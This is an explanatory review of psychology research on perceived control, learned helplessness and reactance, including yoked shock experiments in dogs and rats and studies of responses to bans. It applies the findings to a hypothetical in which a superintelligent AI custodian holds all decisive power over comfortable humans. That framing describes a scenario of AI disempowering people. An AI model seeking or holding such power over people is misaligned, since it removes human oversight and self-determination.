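# Perceived control, learned helplessness and wellbeing, and what they predict for people kept by a superintelligence

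## What is perceived control, and how is it studied?

Perceived control is a person's belief that their own actions affect what happens to them. Since the 1960s, psychologists have taken control away from animals and students in the laboratory, given some back to nursing home residents, and followed survey respondents for years to see whether those who feel in control live better. This research bears on how people would fare if a superintelligent AI kept them safe and well supplied but nothing they did could influence it.

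Writers on AI risk have described several ways in which humans might lose power to AI. In some of them, people live comfortably under a custodian, an AI that provides for them while holding all decisive power over them. Nobody has lived under one, so the evidence has to come from people and animals who lost control in other ways, usually over something unpleasant. How well that evidence applies to life under a custodian depends partly on what researchers meant by "control", and they have meant many different things. *A guide to constructs of control* (Skinner, 1996) sorted more than 100 terms.

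### Real control and the belief in it

Perceived control is a person's belief, true or false, that their actions change how likely an outcome is. They have objective control if their actions do change it. A person can have either without the other. A tenant may stop complaining about a broken boiler because they think it is useless, when the landlord would fix it if they called. A pedestrian may press a disconnected crossing button and feel that it worked.

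Thompson and Schlehofer's *Perceived Control*, a guide for the US National Cancer Institute, divides perceived control into the belief that effective actions exist and the belief that one can carry them out oneself. Someone kept by a superintelligence could retain all their skills and still conclude, correctly, that nothing they could do would affect the large questions.

Researchers measure perceived control by asking people how much control they think they have. In laboratory tasks, they ask about control over one event, often on a scale from 0 to 100. In surveys, they use more general statements. *Socioeconomic Inequalities in Mortality After Age 67*, a study of older people, used a seven-item scale with statements like "I have little control over the things that happen to me". Locus of control scales measure a related belief about whether outcomes in life depend on one's own actions or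 on luck and other people.

Objective control is much harder to measure than perceived control. To know how much control a person has, an experimenter must be able to set it, and *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* points out that this is almost never possible outside the laboratory. So when a survey finds that people who feel in control are happier, it doesn't show whether they actually have the control they feel.

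### Contingency: how much an action changes

The standard measure of objective control is contingency, written ΔP ("delta P"). It compares how often an outcome comes when one acts with how often it comes anyway:

ΔP = P(outcome given action) − P(outcome given no action)

The scale runs from +1 (complete control) through 0 (acting changes nothing) to −1 (acting always prevents the outcome).

If a heating dial warms the room 90% of the time when the occupant turns it and 20% of the time when she doesn't, ΔP is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, which is a good deal of control. If a perfect provider then takes over and warms the room 90% of the time whether or not she turns the dial, ΔP falls to 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. She has lost all control over the heating, but the room is warm at least as often as before. It was already warm 90% of the time if she always turned the dial, and 55% of the time if she turned it on half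 the occasions.

Warmth still follows nine turns of the dial in ten. ΔP fell because warmth became more likely when she did nothing. Even partial help lowers it. If the provider raises the chance of warmth without a turn from 20% to 60%, ΔP drops from 0.7 to 0.3. A provider can therefore lower contingency by helping as well as by obstructing, which is why the custody question is about more than deprivation.

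She might not notice. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) contrasts contingency with contiguity, the mere pairing of an act with an outcome. If she judges by pairing alone, the dial seems to work as well under the provider as it did before. She can discover the difference only by sometimes leaving the dial alone and seeing what happens, so she won't discover it if she turns the dial every evening.

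Experimenters can set ΔP exactly in the laboratory. In *The relationship between mood state and perceived control in contingency learning* (Msetfi, Kornbrot and colleagues, 2015), volunteers chose whether to press a space bar, then listened for a ping. Pressing the bar had no effect on the ping in either condition below. The counts are for a volunteer who presses on 20 of 40 trials.

| | Ping rare | Ping frequent |
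|---|---|---|
| Pressed, ping | 5 | 15 |
| Pressed, no ping | 15 | 5 |
| Did not press, ping | 5 | 15 |
| Did not press, no ping | 15 | 5 |
| ΔP | 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 | 0.75 − 0.75 = 0 |

People are fairly good at judging how much control they have. Reviewing earlier experiments, Msetfi and colleagues note that ratings of control follow even subtle changes in ΔP, but that people tend to report some control where they have none if the outcome occurs often. The right-hand column roughly describes life with the perfect provider.

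ΔP does not measure how good life is. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* allows that uncontrollable surroundings "may be temporarily benign", but argues that people need control in order to respond to new threats and opportunities. People under a custodian therefore have reason to worry both about what they could do if the provision stopped and about whether powerlessness hurts while it continues. The psychological experiments bear mainly on the second concern.

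### Predictability and choice

A working dial also lets the occupant predict when the room will be warm and gives her a choice. Perhaps people benefit from predictability or choice rather than from control itself. The difference matters because a custodian could publish a timetable for everything and offer a menu at every meal without giving up any power.

Langlois, Cramer and Mohagen (2002), in *Isolating the Effects of Control, Choice, and Prediction*, use rain to illustrate the difference between control and prediction. Someone who seeds the clouds and expects a shower has both. Someone who reads the forecast has only prediction, and someone caught in a sudden storm has neither. It is also possible to have control without prediction. A diner who orders from a menu in a language they can't read determines which dish arrives without knowing what it will be. Seligman, however, once called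 the problem of separating control from prediction "next to logically impossible".

They then tested students with pairs of sealed envelopes. Either one envelope meant 2 minutes of dull work and the other 20, or both meant the same amount, and a sign told students whether the envelopes differed. Some students picked an envelope, while for others a coin or a spinner decided. In the first experiment, with 63 students, those who chose between different envelopes reported more control than those who chose between identical ones. Students who chose between identical envelopes reported no more control than those who watched the experimenter flip a coin. A second experiment, with 244 students, had much the same results, and it made no difference whether students learned their result before they rated their control. Feelings of helplessness differed between the groups only in the second experiment.

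So an empty choice did not create a sense of control, at least in students who had just read a sign telling them it was empty. Animals, though, may value choosing even when it brings no better result. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* (Englund and Cronin, 2023) describes monkeys that preferred to pick the order of their tasks even when the computer's order matched their own earlier picks. This is evidence of what the monkeys preferred, whereas the students rated how much control they had.

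The envelopes also show why ΔP is disputed as a measure of control. A student choosing between two sealed envelopes with different tasks can't improve her chance of getting the short task by picking left over right, so ΔP is zero, but her pick still decides which task she gets. Cramer, Nickels and DeBlock (2023), in *Perceived Control in Multiple Option Scenarios*, count this as control and measure it by the percentage of pairs of options that lead to different outcomes. This is 100% when two options lead to outcomes A and B, and 67% when three options lead to A, A and B.

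Their own test gives the idea only weak support. Among 496 students, those who had two different options and rated their control before picking gave it an average of 26 out of 100, compared with 3 for students with two identical options. With three or more options the difference disappeared, and no group averaged above 31. Blind influence seems to give people some sense of control, but not much. ΔP is still the better measure of the ability to steer.

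### Control over the day and control over the rules

The occupant with the working dial has a ΔP of 0.7 for tonight's warmth. If the building's owner alone decides whether the dial stays connected next winter, the occupant's ΔP for that decision is 0. She has local control, meaning control over her daily affairs, but none over the rules that govern them. A custodian that granted every request about dinner and bedtime would leave people in the same position.

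Feelings of control divide along similar lines. The University of British Columbia's questionnaire page, *Spheres of Control (SOC) inventory*, separates control over personal achievement, personal relations, and the social and political world. People can score high on one scale and low on another, but they usually score highest on personal achievement and lowest on the political scale. UBC Sauder's *Spheres of Control* quotes the political item "With enough effort we can wipe out political corruption". Many people therefore already feel in charge of their own lives but much less in charge of their government. This is some reason to think that control over their own lives could do much to sustain people's wellbeing under a custodian. The reason is limited, because citizens who feel they have little political influence may still have some.

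Nursing homes are a closer comparison. *Wishes and Needs of Nursing Home Residents*, a review of published studies, found that residents want a say both in daily matters, such as when they get up and what they eat, and in far-reaching decisions. Residents interviewed for *Residents' experiences of paternalism in nursing homes* took it for granted that caregivers made the decisions, though most felt they could "express wishes" and that staff would listen.

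Washington State law goes further. According to the *Resident Council Toolkit* (2025), a care home there must listen to its residents' group and act on the group's grievances and recommendations about proposed policy. This gives residents some influence over the rules, but only because the state can enforce the duty. No higher authority would be able to enforce such a duty on a superintelligent custodian.

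### The yoked design

Suppose the occupant with the working dial turns out happier than a neighbour without one. She may simply be warmer. To find out whether control itself matters, a researcher has to give two subjects the same events and give only one of them control. The yoked design does this. Seligman and Maier used it in the 1960s, with a third group that got no shocks, in the dog experiments behind the idea of learned helplessness, the passivity that can follow events one could not control. Baratta and colleagues describe the version for rats:

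1. The experimenter puts a rat in a small box with a wheel and gives it a series of shocks to the tail. Turning the wheel ends each shock.
2. A yoked partner in an identical box gets the same shocks at the same moments. They stop when the other rat turns its wheel. The partner's own wheel does nothing.
3. Another rat spends the session in the same kind of box and gets no shocks.
4. The experimenter later gives all the rats the same test, for instance a new shock that any of them could escape.

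The rat with the working wheel and its yoked partner receive physically identical shocks, so the shocks cannot explain any later difference in their behavior. Comparing the rat that had control with an unshocked rat shows how much harm the shocks do even when the animal has control. Many studies leave out the animals with control and compare only shocked and unshocked ones. Baratta and colleagues object that this fails to separate the effect of helplessness from the effect of stress. Some harms do not depend on control. Shocked rats lose some of their taste for sugar water and run less, to the same degree whether or not they could stop the shocks.

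Yoking gives both rats the same shocks, but it does not separate control from predictability. A rat that ends the shock itself also has a good idea of when it will end, and its partner does not.

The same logic applies to pleasant events. Englund and Cronin report that captive marmosets, which are small monkeys, did better with extra heat and light, and better still when they could control them. We can attribute the second gain to control only if the animals got the same heat and light at the same times in both conditions. Experimenters can ensure this by yoking.

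Experiments on people use milder events. Meier, Meine and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct trajectories of perceived control over aversive stimulation predict affective reactions*, gave volunteers bursts of noise and unpleasant shocks to the hand. Fifty could end each bout by working out which key went with which shape on a screen. Another 80 were told that the right key would end the bout, but their keys did nothing, and the length of each bout was set from the averages of people who had control. Bouts lasted 9.2 seconds on average in both groups. A further 38 volunteers had no noise or shocks.

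Having control made people feel much less helpless, but it made no reliable difference to their depression or anxiety scores and reduced negative mood only in women. How much control people believed they had was a somewhat better guide to their mood. Depression scores rose more in people whose sense of control stayed low throughout than in those for whom it stayed middling, even after Meier and colleagues adjusted for who actually had control. Of the 80 people whose keys did nothing, 38 were not in the group whose sense of control stayed low.

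This evidence is limited because the researchers randomly assigned real control but not the beliefs, and the low group also sat through slightly more noise and shock. When the researchers tried to raise some volunteers' confidence beforehand, by giving them flattering false feedback about how well they coped and asking them to recall past successes, the confidence ratings did not change.

### What the studies count as wellbeing

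In that experiment, the results differed for helplessness, depression, anxiety and mood, all measured by questionnaires filled in on the same day. In other studies, too, "wellbeing" can mean mood, a depression score, how active someone is, their health, or whether they are still alive some years later, and each study measures only some of these.

*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (Langer and Rodin, 1976), the best-known nursing-home experiment, looked at residents' alertness, active participation and general sense of wellbeing. The World Database of Happiness entry *Langer & Rodin (1976)* lists a single happiness question, which asked how happy residents were in general. Long-run surveys can count deaths, which are less open to interpretation but reveal little about how people felt during the study.

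The effect of control can differ between experiments even on the same measure. Englund and Cronin cite an experiment in which monkeys that could press a lever to avoid an unpleasant noise had about as much of the stress hormone cortisol as monkeys that never heard it, while monkeys without the lever had more. But in rats described by Baratta and colleagues, the stress-hormone response to shock was the same whether or not the rats could control the shock. A custodian with excellent medicine might also lengthen people's lives while their mood got worse, and a study that counted only deaths would record that as a success.

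## What did the learned helplessness experiments find, and why was the theory reversed?

Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier, two graduate students at the University of Pennsylvania, came across learned helplessness by accident in the mid-1960s while testing a theory of how animals learn to avoid danger. They paired a tone with shocks that dogs could not control, then put the dogs in a shuttle box, which has two compartments with a barrier between them. Dogs normally learn within a few trials to end the shock by jumping the barrier, but most of these dogs never did. Maier, Peterson and Schwartz (2000), in *From Helplessness to Hope*, recall that the laboratory regarded this largely as a nuisance and got round it by doing the avoidance training first. Seligman and Maier, also graduate students, thought the dogs' failure to learn might be more interesting than the theory.

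### The dogs

Overmier and Seligman (1967), in *Effects of Inescapable Shock upon Subsequent Escape and Avoidance Responding*, found that inescapable shocks were enough to make dogs later fail to escape shock in the shuttle box. They also tested two simple explanations. One was that the dogs had got used to shock and no longer minded it, but stronger shocks in the shuttle box did not make them any better at escaping. The other was that the dogs had learned some movement during the first shocks that later got in the way of jumping. To test this, the experimenters paralysed some dogs with curare before the inescapable shocks so that they could not practise any movement. These dogs still did badly afterwards. Overmier and Seligman speculated that the cause was "a learned 'helplessness'".

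Seligman and Maier then used the yoked design to test whether lack of control was responsible. The experiment had three groups of eight dogs (Maier and Seligman, 1976, *Learned Helplessness*). Dogs in the first group hung in a hammock and could end each shock by pressing a panel with their noses. Their yoked partners had panels that did nothing, and the third group got no shocks in the hammock.

All 24 dogs went into the shuttle box a day later. In the laboratory's standard test, a light dimmed and the shock began 10 seconds afterwards. A dog could avoid the shock by jumping before it began, or end it by jumping afterwards. If the dog did not jump within a minute of the light dimming, the trial ended.

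Six of the eight yoked dogs failed completely to escape. The dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks jumped readily, as did the dogs that had received no earlier shocks.

The group of eight dogs was small, but the laboratory went on to study about 150 dogs that had received inescapable shock. About two thirds failed to learn to escape. The other third escaped as efficiently as untreated dogs, and no dog fell in between. Among several hundred dogs with no earlier shocks, about 95% learned to escape. A typical helpless dog ran around for half a minute, then lay down and whined until the shock stopped, and on later trials it gave up sooner. These dogs could still jump the barrier. Some crossed it between trials, and dogs that had repeatedly failed to escape often leapt across at the end of the session when someone opened the door on the far side.

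Maier and Seligman suspected that the dogs' lives before they reached the laboratory explained why a third resisted helplessness and why a few untreated dogs were helpless anyway.

Experimenters found similar effects in cats and goldfish. The effect was harder to produce in rats, which still learned to press a lever once or run across a box after inescapable shock, and failed only at more difficult tasks, such as running across and back. The proportion of animals affected also varies. *Sex-Specific Brain Transcriptional Signatures in Human MDD*, a review of research on depression, cites a mouse experiment in which only 22% became helpless. Uncontrollable shock clearly can make animals passive, but it leaves many unaffected.

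### The original theory

Maier and Seligman explained the dogs' passivity by what the dogs had learned:

1. While a dog is in the hammock with no working panel, the shock is equally likely to end whatever the dog does. ΔP is zero for every action.
2. The dog learns this.
3. It expects the same to hold in the future, including in new places.
4. Animals try to escape partly because they expect relief, so the dog now has less reason to try.
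5. If it does jump and the shock stops, its earlier learning makes it harder for it to connect the two.

Many psychologists resisted the theory because the behaviourism of the time explained learning as the pairing of a response with a reward. An animal that learned only this way could not learn that its actions made no difference. Some critics proposed that inescapable shock made animals sluggish by depleting a brain chemical needed for movement. Researchers tested this with tasks in which an animal had to hold still to end the shock. Animals that had earlier received uncontrollable shock kept moving and failed to learn, which sluggishness could not explain.

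The theory gave no special role to pain or stress. Baratta and colleagues recall that Maier and Seligman even expected "inescapable food" to interfere with later learning as inescapable shock did. If they were right, people whose custodian provided everything regardless of what they did would learn, like the shocked dogs, that their actions made no difference.

### Students and noise

Hiroto (1974) used students and loud noise instead of dogs and shocks, and reported a complete replication of learned helplessness in people. Students who had first heard noise they could not stop were later worse at escaping and avoiding noise they could control. Other experimenters used noise or unsolvable anagrams. The later test was often a finger shuttle box, a small version of the dogs' apparatus.

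Hiroto also found that students with an external locus of control, who generally put outcomes down to luck or other people, were more helpless than those with an internal one. Students told that the task depended on chance were more helpless than those told it depended on skill. Actual lack of control, an external locus of control and the chance instructions all impaired performance in similar ways. Hiroto speculated that all three led people to expect that acting would make no difference.

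The instructions are the most useful part for separating real from perceived control, because they could make students do worse without changing how much control they had. But this was an effect on performance in a laboratory task, which is weak evidence of how the students felt.

Hiroto and Seligman (1975) found that unsolvable problems and inescapable noise had similar effects on later tasks, and suggested that helplessness might be an "induced 'trait'". Maier and Seligman's example of helplessness in people looks milder than that. A student who has sat through inescapable noise works on a series of anagrams that all follow the same letter pattern. He fails most of the early ones, giving up after about a minute on each. Then he solves six in a row, slowly, notices the pattern and does the last three immediately, whereas the typical helpless dog failed on every trial.

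### What the theory could not explain

The effect of inescapable shock lasted only two or three days. If the dogs had learned that acting was useless, they should have remembered it for longer. But dogs that had also failed in the shuttle box soon after the shocks still failed after a week's rest.

The theory also explained too little. Animals that had received inescapable shock ate and drank less, slept badly, fought less and avoided company. They learned new fears more strongly and were slower to lose them. Animals that could control the same shocks showed none of these changes. An expectation that acting is useless might explain why a dog stops jumping, but it doesn't obviously explain why the dog would eat less.

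Maier and Seligman had assumed that uncontrollability did the damage and that shock by itself was harmless to later learning. They had not considered that prolonged shock might make any animal passive and fearful, and that control might prevent this. Both explanations predict the results for the dogs, in which the yoked group failed to escape and the other two groups succeeded. Both also fit Hiroto's results with noise. To choose between them, researchers had to look at how the brain responds to control.

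### The reversal

Maier and Seligman reversed their theory in 2016, and Baratta and colleagues set out the new version in 2023. Maier had been moving towards it since at least 2005, when he said in the NIH press release *Rat Brain's Executive Hub Quells Alarm Center if Stress is Controllable* that "it is control that is the active ingredient".

According to the new theory, passivity is the default response to prolonged aversive events and doesn't have to be learned. What the animal learns is that it has control. The theory centres on the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem that sends the chemical messenger serotonin to much of the brain.

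1. Shock excites the dorsal raphe nucleus whether or not the animal can control it.
2. If nothing holds the nucleus back, it releases a large amount of serotonin. In some areas this increases fear, and in others it inhibits escape or interferes with learning.
3. If the animal can end the shock, circuits that include the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, register the link between its action and the outcome.
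4. The prefrontal cortex then activates cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus that inhibit its serotonin cells.

Baratta and colleagues report strong evidence for the dorsal raphe nucleus's role in helplessness. When experimenters destroyed it, or used drugs to quiet its serotonin cells during the shocks or the later test, inescapable shock no longer made rats helpless. When they activated those cells with a drug and gave no shocks, the rats behaved as if they had been through inescapable shock.

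This also explains why the effects are broad but brief. The nucleus connects to areas involved in fear, escape and learning. Its serotonin cells have receptors that normally limit their activity, and high levels of serotonin make those receptors less sensitive for a few days. During that time, even a mild event, such as five minutes with a young rat, produces an exaggerated response.

The nucleus itself probably can't detect whether a shock is controllable, because it has only about 30,000 neurons in a rat and lacks the necessary information about touch and movement. Control also doesn't seem to work by reducing the signals that excite the nucleus. *Activation of a Habenulo–Raphe Circuit Is Critical*, a study of male rats, found that the lateral habenula, an important source of this excitation, was just as active when the rats had control. The remaining candidate was the prefrontal cortex,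 which supplies nearly all of the direct input to the nucleus from the brain's outer layer.

The reversal changes what the animal experiments predict for people living in comfort. Under the original theory, uncontrollability itself did the damage, so comfortable people with no control would be at risk. Under the revised theory, the damage comes from prolonged aversive events, and people whom a superintelligence kept safe and well fed would experience few of those. They could still become bored or resentful, or suffer from powerlessness in some other way, but the shock experiments would not be evidence of that.

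### Switching the prefrontal cortex off and on

José Amat, Maier and their colleagues tested the theory in two experiments on rats, using the wheel boxes and yoked pairs. *Previous Experience with Behavioral Control over Stress* (Amat, Paul and colleagues, 2006) describes the procedure in detail. Each session had 100 shocks, about a minute apart. At first, a quarter turn of the wheel ended the shock for both rats in a pair. As the rat with the working wheel got faster, it had to turn the wheel further, up to four full turns, so that the experimenters could be sure it had learned what to do. Any shock the rat had not ended within 30 seconds stopped automatically.

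In the silencing experiment, published in 2005, the researchers injected the rats' medial prefrontal cortex with muscimol, a drug that temporarily suppresses nerve cell activity, before the session. The rats with working wheels still learned to turn them to end the shocks, just as well as untreated rats did. But their dorsal raphe nuclei were as active as those of rats without control, and afterwards they had the same trouble learning to escape and the same exaggerated fear.

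The drug made no difference to the yoked rats, which were as helpless as usual, but it removed the protection that the other rats got from having control. This counts against the original theory, because if the prefrontal cortex made rats helpless by detecting that they had no control, silencing it should have protected the yoked rats.

Maier, Amat and colleagues (2006) describe the opposite experiment in *Behavioral control, the medial prefrontal cortex, and resilience*. The researchers injected picrotoxin, which increases the output of the prefrontal cortex, and then gave the rats escapable or inescapable shocks. The next day they tested the rats in a shuttle box. Without the drug, rats that had received inescapable shocks did badly, as usual. With the drug, they showed no impairment, although nothing they did had affected the shocks. Their dorsal raphe nuclei had also responded as if the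 shocks were controllable.

Together, the two experiments suggest that the protection depends on activity in the prefrontal cortex, which real control normally produces but a drug can produce too. The rats in the first experiment had control but didn't benefit from it, while the yoked rats in the second got the benefit even though they had no control. The experiments don't show that believing in control is as good as having it, because the rats received a drug, and nobody knows whether it gave them anything like a belief.

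Baratta and colleagues describe another result that favours the new theory. They put groups of rats in a cage with a cold floor and one warm spot, which had room for only one rat. Rats that had controlled shocks a week earlier held the spot for longer than rats that had never been shocked. Yoked rats did no better or worse than the unshocked rats. If control only spared rats the harm of uncontrollable shocks, the rats that had it should have done only about as well as the unshocked rats. An early experience of control can also protect rats from helplessness when they later receive uncontrollable shocks.

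Much of this work comes from Maier's laboratory and its former members, and the groups of rats are often small, with seven or eight in some measurements. But several kinds of experiment support the same conclusion, including those in which researchers destroyed the nucleus, silenced the prefrontal cortex or activated it.

### When control did not protect

Nearly all the early rat experiments used males. When Baratta's group and others tested females, control gave them no protection. Female rats learned to turn the wheel as well as males did, but afterwards they were as fearful, as unsociable and as poor at escaping as their yoked partners. Having control also did not reduce activity in their dorsal raphe nuclei or protect them against later uncontrollable shocks.

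Male and female rats seem to differ because they learned to use the wheel in different ways. In goal-directed learning, animals keep track of whether an action changes the outcome, and they stop if it no longer does. In habit learning, a situation comes to trigger the action automatically. Males mostly used the brain's goal-directed system to turn the wheel, and females mostly used the habit system. When the researchers shut down the habit system in females, control protected them too. Blocking one type of dopamine receptor in the prefrontal cortex had the same effect. Dopamine there rose only briefly in males during the session but stayed high in females, which may have pushed the females towards habit.

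The results in males support the same conclusion. When researchers interfered with part of the goal-directed system in male rats, the rats still ended the shocks but lost the protection. Interfering with part of the habit system left the protection intact. An animal can therefore use its control to end a shock without being protected by it. If people work similarly, a routine that someone follows without thinking might benefit them less than one they know they could change.

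Baratta and colleagues urge researchers to look for sex differences in people, but they don't claim that women respond like female rats. The human evidence so far doesn't suggest a simple match, since only the women's mood benefited from control in Meier and colleagues' experiment.

Even in male rats, control prevents only some of the effects of shock, so a controllable shock is not equivalent to a milder one. The stress-hormone response, the loss of interest in sugar water and running, and the changes in heart and immune function are the same with or without control. Control reduces a rat's learned fears, but not its tendency to freeze at the smell of a predator. Baratta and colleagues argue that control can prevent only the effects that the relevant prefrontal circuits regulate.

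### From rats to people

Reviewers are cautious about how much of this applies to humans. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025), in *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, conclude that inescapable threat can produce some of the same responses in people as in animals. But people also look for reasons why they failed, and may not carry their helplessness from one setting into another. Tafet and Ortiz Alonso accept much of the new brain research but still describe helplessness as learned. They hypothesize that training could teach people to feel in control.

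The link to depression is uncertain too. Researchers have used learned helplessness as an animal model of depression since the 1970s, but Maier and colleagues argued in 2006 that the changes in rats looked much more like anxiety. Yamamoto, Hirakata and Toda (2026), in *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, consider the model useful for studying brain circuits, but report that researchers still disagree about serotonin's part in human depression. One large review found no consistent link between depression and low serotonin, though critics have attacked its methods. In helpless rats, the dorsal raphe nucleus releases too much serotonin, which does not fit neatly with the idea that depressed people have too little.

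*Neurobiology and systems biology of stress resilience*, another review, treats the control circuit as established in male rodents specifically. Baratta and colleagues note that scientists are unsure which part of the human prefrontal cortex corresponds to the part that matters in rats. Even in rats, perhaps only 5% of the output cells in the relevant layer connect to the dorsal raphe nucleus, so stimulating the equivalent area in a person would also affect many other circuits.

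## Do people fight the loss of freedom before they give up?

The typical helpless dog struggled briefly before it gave up. People often do the same, and sometimes they want a thing more once somebody has taken it away. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm gave the name reactance to the drive to win back a freedom that someone has threatened or removed. If he was right, people who have just lost control should at first try harder to regain it instead of giving up as the dogs did.

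### What counts as a freedom

According to *New Directions in Reactance Research*, Brehm's theory is that people see themselves as having specific freedoms and react when they lose one. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026) write in *Don't Tread on Me*, a handbook chapter on the theory, that people react only if they know about the freedom and feel able to use it. So people will not fight for a freedom they never thought they had, though they may fight for one they had little wish to use.

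A ban removes a freedom completely, while pressure or persuasion only threatens it. Kindness can also threaten a freedom, as when a favour leaves someone feeling obliged to return it.

Brehm expected reactance to be stronger when the freedom matters more and when the threat is more severe. Experiments support the prediction about severity. He also expected more reactance when people lose a larger share of their freedoms and when nothing else would meet the same need. Rosenberg and colleagues cite one early experiment for the prediction about share and one against it, and very little research on the prediction about substitutes. More evidence on both would be useful because anyone who came under a custodian would lose many freedoms at once, some of them irreplaceable.

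People show reactance by getting angry, arguing, disparaging whoever restricted them, or doing the forbidden thing. When the drinking age for American college students rose from 18 to 21, those who became too young to drink legally drank more. People also come to value what they have lost. In an experiment Brehm and others published in 1966, participants rated a record much more desirable after learning they could not choose it as a gift.

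Early researchers inferred reactance from effects like these. Recent researchers also ask people directly about anger and negative thoughts. *Legitimate vs. illegitimate restrictions* cites an analysis of 20 studies that supports treating the two together as reactance.

### From fighting to giving up

By the mid-1970s psychologists had one theory in which losing control made people try harder and another in which it made them stop trying. Camille Wortman and Brehm combined the two in 1975:

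1. Someone who expects to control an outcome finds that they can't. They feel reactance, so they become angry and try harder.
2. Each further failure makes them less confident that control is possible.
3. Once they conclude that it isn't, they stop trying and become passive.
4. Someone who never expected control has no freedom to defend. They skip the fight and become passive straight away.
5. If the outcome is important, people fight harder at first and become more passive afterwards.

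Suppose the heating dials in a block of flats stop working. The invented figures below show how many minutes each of three tenants would spend on their next attempt to get the heating back.

| Failed attempts so far | Expected control, freezing weather | Expected control, mild weather | Never expected control, freezing weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 20 | 13 | 3 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 2 |
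| 6 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

The first tenant's effort would rise to a peak and then fall well below where it started. The second tenant's would follow the same pattern with a smaller rise and fall, and the third tenant's would only fall.

An experimenter who tested the first tenant only after three failures would conclude that losing control had made no difference. The model is hard to refute because it does not specify how many failures turn effort into passivity. Whether people try harder or give up, a supporter can say that the number of failures was right for that result. A fair test has to include at least two different amounts of failure.

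### Testing the curve

The idea of a curve came partly from an experiment with an unexpected result. In *Effects of experimentally induced expectancies of external control*, Roth and Bootzin (1974) gave students problems with random feedback, so being told "right" or "wrong" had nothing to do with their answers. They expected this to make the students helpless, but in a later task these students made more attempts to control something unpleasant than the comparison group did. The experiment had only 28 students. Roth and Bootzin suggested that a little experience of having no control might make people act more, and a lot might make them act less.

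Roth and Kubal (1975), in *Effects of noncontingent reinforcement on tasks of differing importance*, varied how much random feedback 63 undergraduates received and how important the task seemed. Some students later did better than they otherwise would have, and others did worse. Helplessness was more likely after more random feedback and when the task seemed important.

This is good evidence for a curve, because the same experiment produced both effects. It supports only half of Wortman and Brehm's prediction about importance, because they also expected importance to strengthen the early burst of effort. The groups were also small, since the 63 students were split by both amount and importance.

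In *Reactance and Helplessness Following Exposure to Unsolvable Problems*, Mikulincer (1988) sorted students by whether they usually blamed themselves or outside causes for bad events, then gave them zero, one or four unsolvable problems. After one problem, the students who blamed themselves were more frustrated and hostile than those who blamed outside causes, and did better on the next task. After four, the students who blamed themselves felt more incompetent and did worse.

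The model predicts this if people who blame themselves also tend to expect control. But self-blame and expecting control are not quite the same, because a student can blame himself for failing when he thinks he lacks the ability to do better. Hiroto had also found the reverse, that students with an external locus of control were more helpless.

Another attempt, the thesis *Personal control in organizations*, used Wortman and Brehm's model and several levels of helplessness training, but its results did not support its hypotheses about how individuals would react. Peggy Thoits reviewed research on whether uncontrollable stress makes people give up or try harder, and called the experimental findings inconsistent. People probably do try harder at first, but experimenters can't reliably produce this effect.

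The experiments also don't show how long a burst of effort might last outside the laboratory. Mikulincer's self-blaming students went from trying harder to doing worse somewhere between one and four unsolvable problems, but people who lost something they had relied on all their lives might fight for years.

### Accepting what is certain

People who lose a freedom may also come to value it less and think better of the restriction. Psychologists call this rationalisation, the opposite of reactance. *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons, 2012) proposed that the response depends on whether the restriction is certain.

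In the first experiment, 76 undergraduates read that experts thought lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. Another read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. The last group read that the law still needed a majority vote, which it would probably get. All the students then rated how much they would support lower limits and how annoyed they would be.

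Compared with students who had not read about a law, those who thought the law was certain were more favourable to lower limits, and those who thought it might still fail were less favourable. The second difference narrowly missed statistical significance across the whole sample. Both effects were clear among students who drove often but did not appear among those who rarely drove.

Another possible explanation was that a law that is certain to pass may simply sound like a better law, since nobody seems to oppose it. So in a second experiment, with 258 American adults, Laurin and colleagues described a ban on using a phone while driving and told half that it concerned India. Any hint about the law's quality was the same for both countries, but only the American ban would affect the participants.

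Some Americans expected a ban at home on using a phone while driving, and others read about such a ban in India. When the ban was certain, those who expected it at home said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them than those who read about India did. When the ban at home was uncertain, they said it mattered more, even when the chance of officials voting it down was "quite small". Among people who read about India, the certainty of the ban made no significant difference.

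That small chance was enough to turn acceptance into resentment. But the experiment had only about 32 people in each group, and they were rating a law they had just read about. Both laws were minor and had an obvious benefit. Laurin and colleagues doubted that people would rationalise every certain restriction, such as the American government suddenly announcing that it would arrange all marriages. They also thought that whether people believed a restriction was permanent might matter much more than whether it really was.

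Later experiments have not settled whether certainty is what reduces reactance. *Turning Restriction Into Change* compared a voluntary environmental scheme with two mandatory versions, one absolute and one less so. Among about 110 participants, neither mandatory version produced significantly more reactance than the voluntary one, so there was little reactance for certainty to reduce. Laurin, Kay and colleagues (2013), in *Response to restrictive policies*, found that people responded favourably to restrictive policies when nothing drew their attention to the restriction, or when something did but they had little mental capacity to spare.

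### What happens when a real ban begins

On 1 January 1972 the county around Miami banned laundry detergents containing phosphates. Seven to nine weeks later, interviewers for *Antipollution Measures and Psychological Reactance Theory* (Mazis, 1975) questioned 76 women there and 45 in Tampa, where phosphates were still legal. If people simply accept what has already happened, the Miami women should have lost interest in phosphates by then.

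After phosphate detergents were banned in Miami, women there rated them higher than women in Tampa did on all seven qualities. For stain removal, the averages were 8.0 in Miami and 7.0 in Tampa on an 11-point scale. The Miami women were also less keen on laws against phosphates. Some people in Miami smuggled detergent in from neighbouring counties or had stockpiled it before the ban.

Women who had just had to try the alternatives may have rated phosphate detergents higher merely by comparison. Mazis recognised this problem and put more weight on a comparison within Miami. One manufacturer had quickly brought out phosphate-free versions of its brands, so 23 of the women could keep buying their usual brand, while 44 had to switch. Those who had to switch rated their new detergent lower, giving it 6.1 on stain removal, against 7.4 from the women who had kept their brand. Mazis found no significant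 differences between the ratings of the various phosphate-free brands, so he attributed the gap to reactance. However, he had no ratings from before the ban, and the women were not randomly assigned to switch or keep their brand.

Laurin and colleagues could reasonably reply that this ban was not absolute, because anyone with a car could get round it. But hardly any real ban is absolute by that standard. If researchers decide how certain a restriction was only after seeing how people responded, Laurin and colleagues' theory becomes as hard to refute as Wortman and Brehm's.

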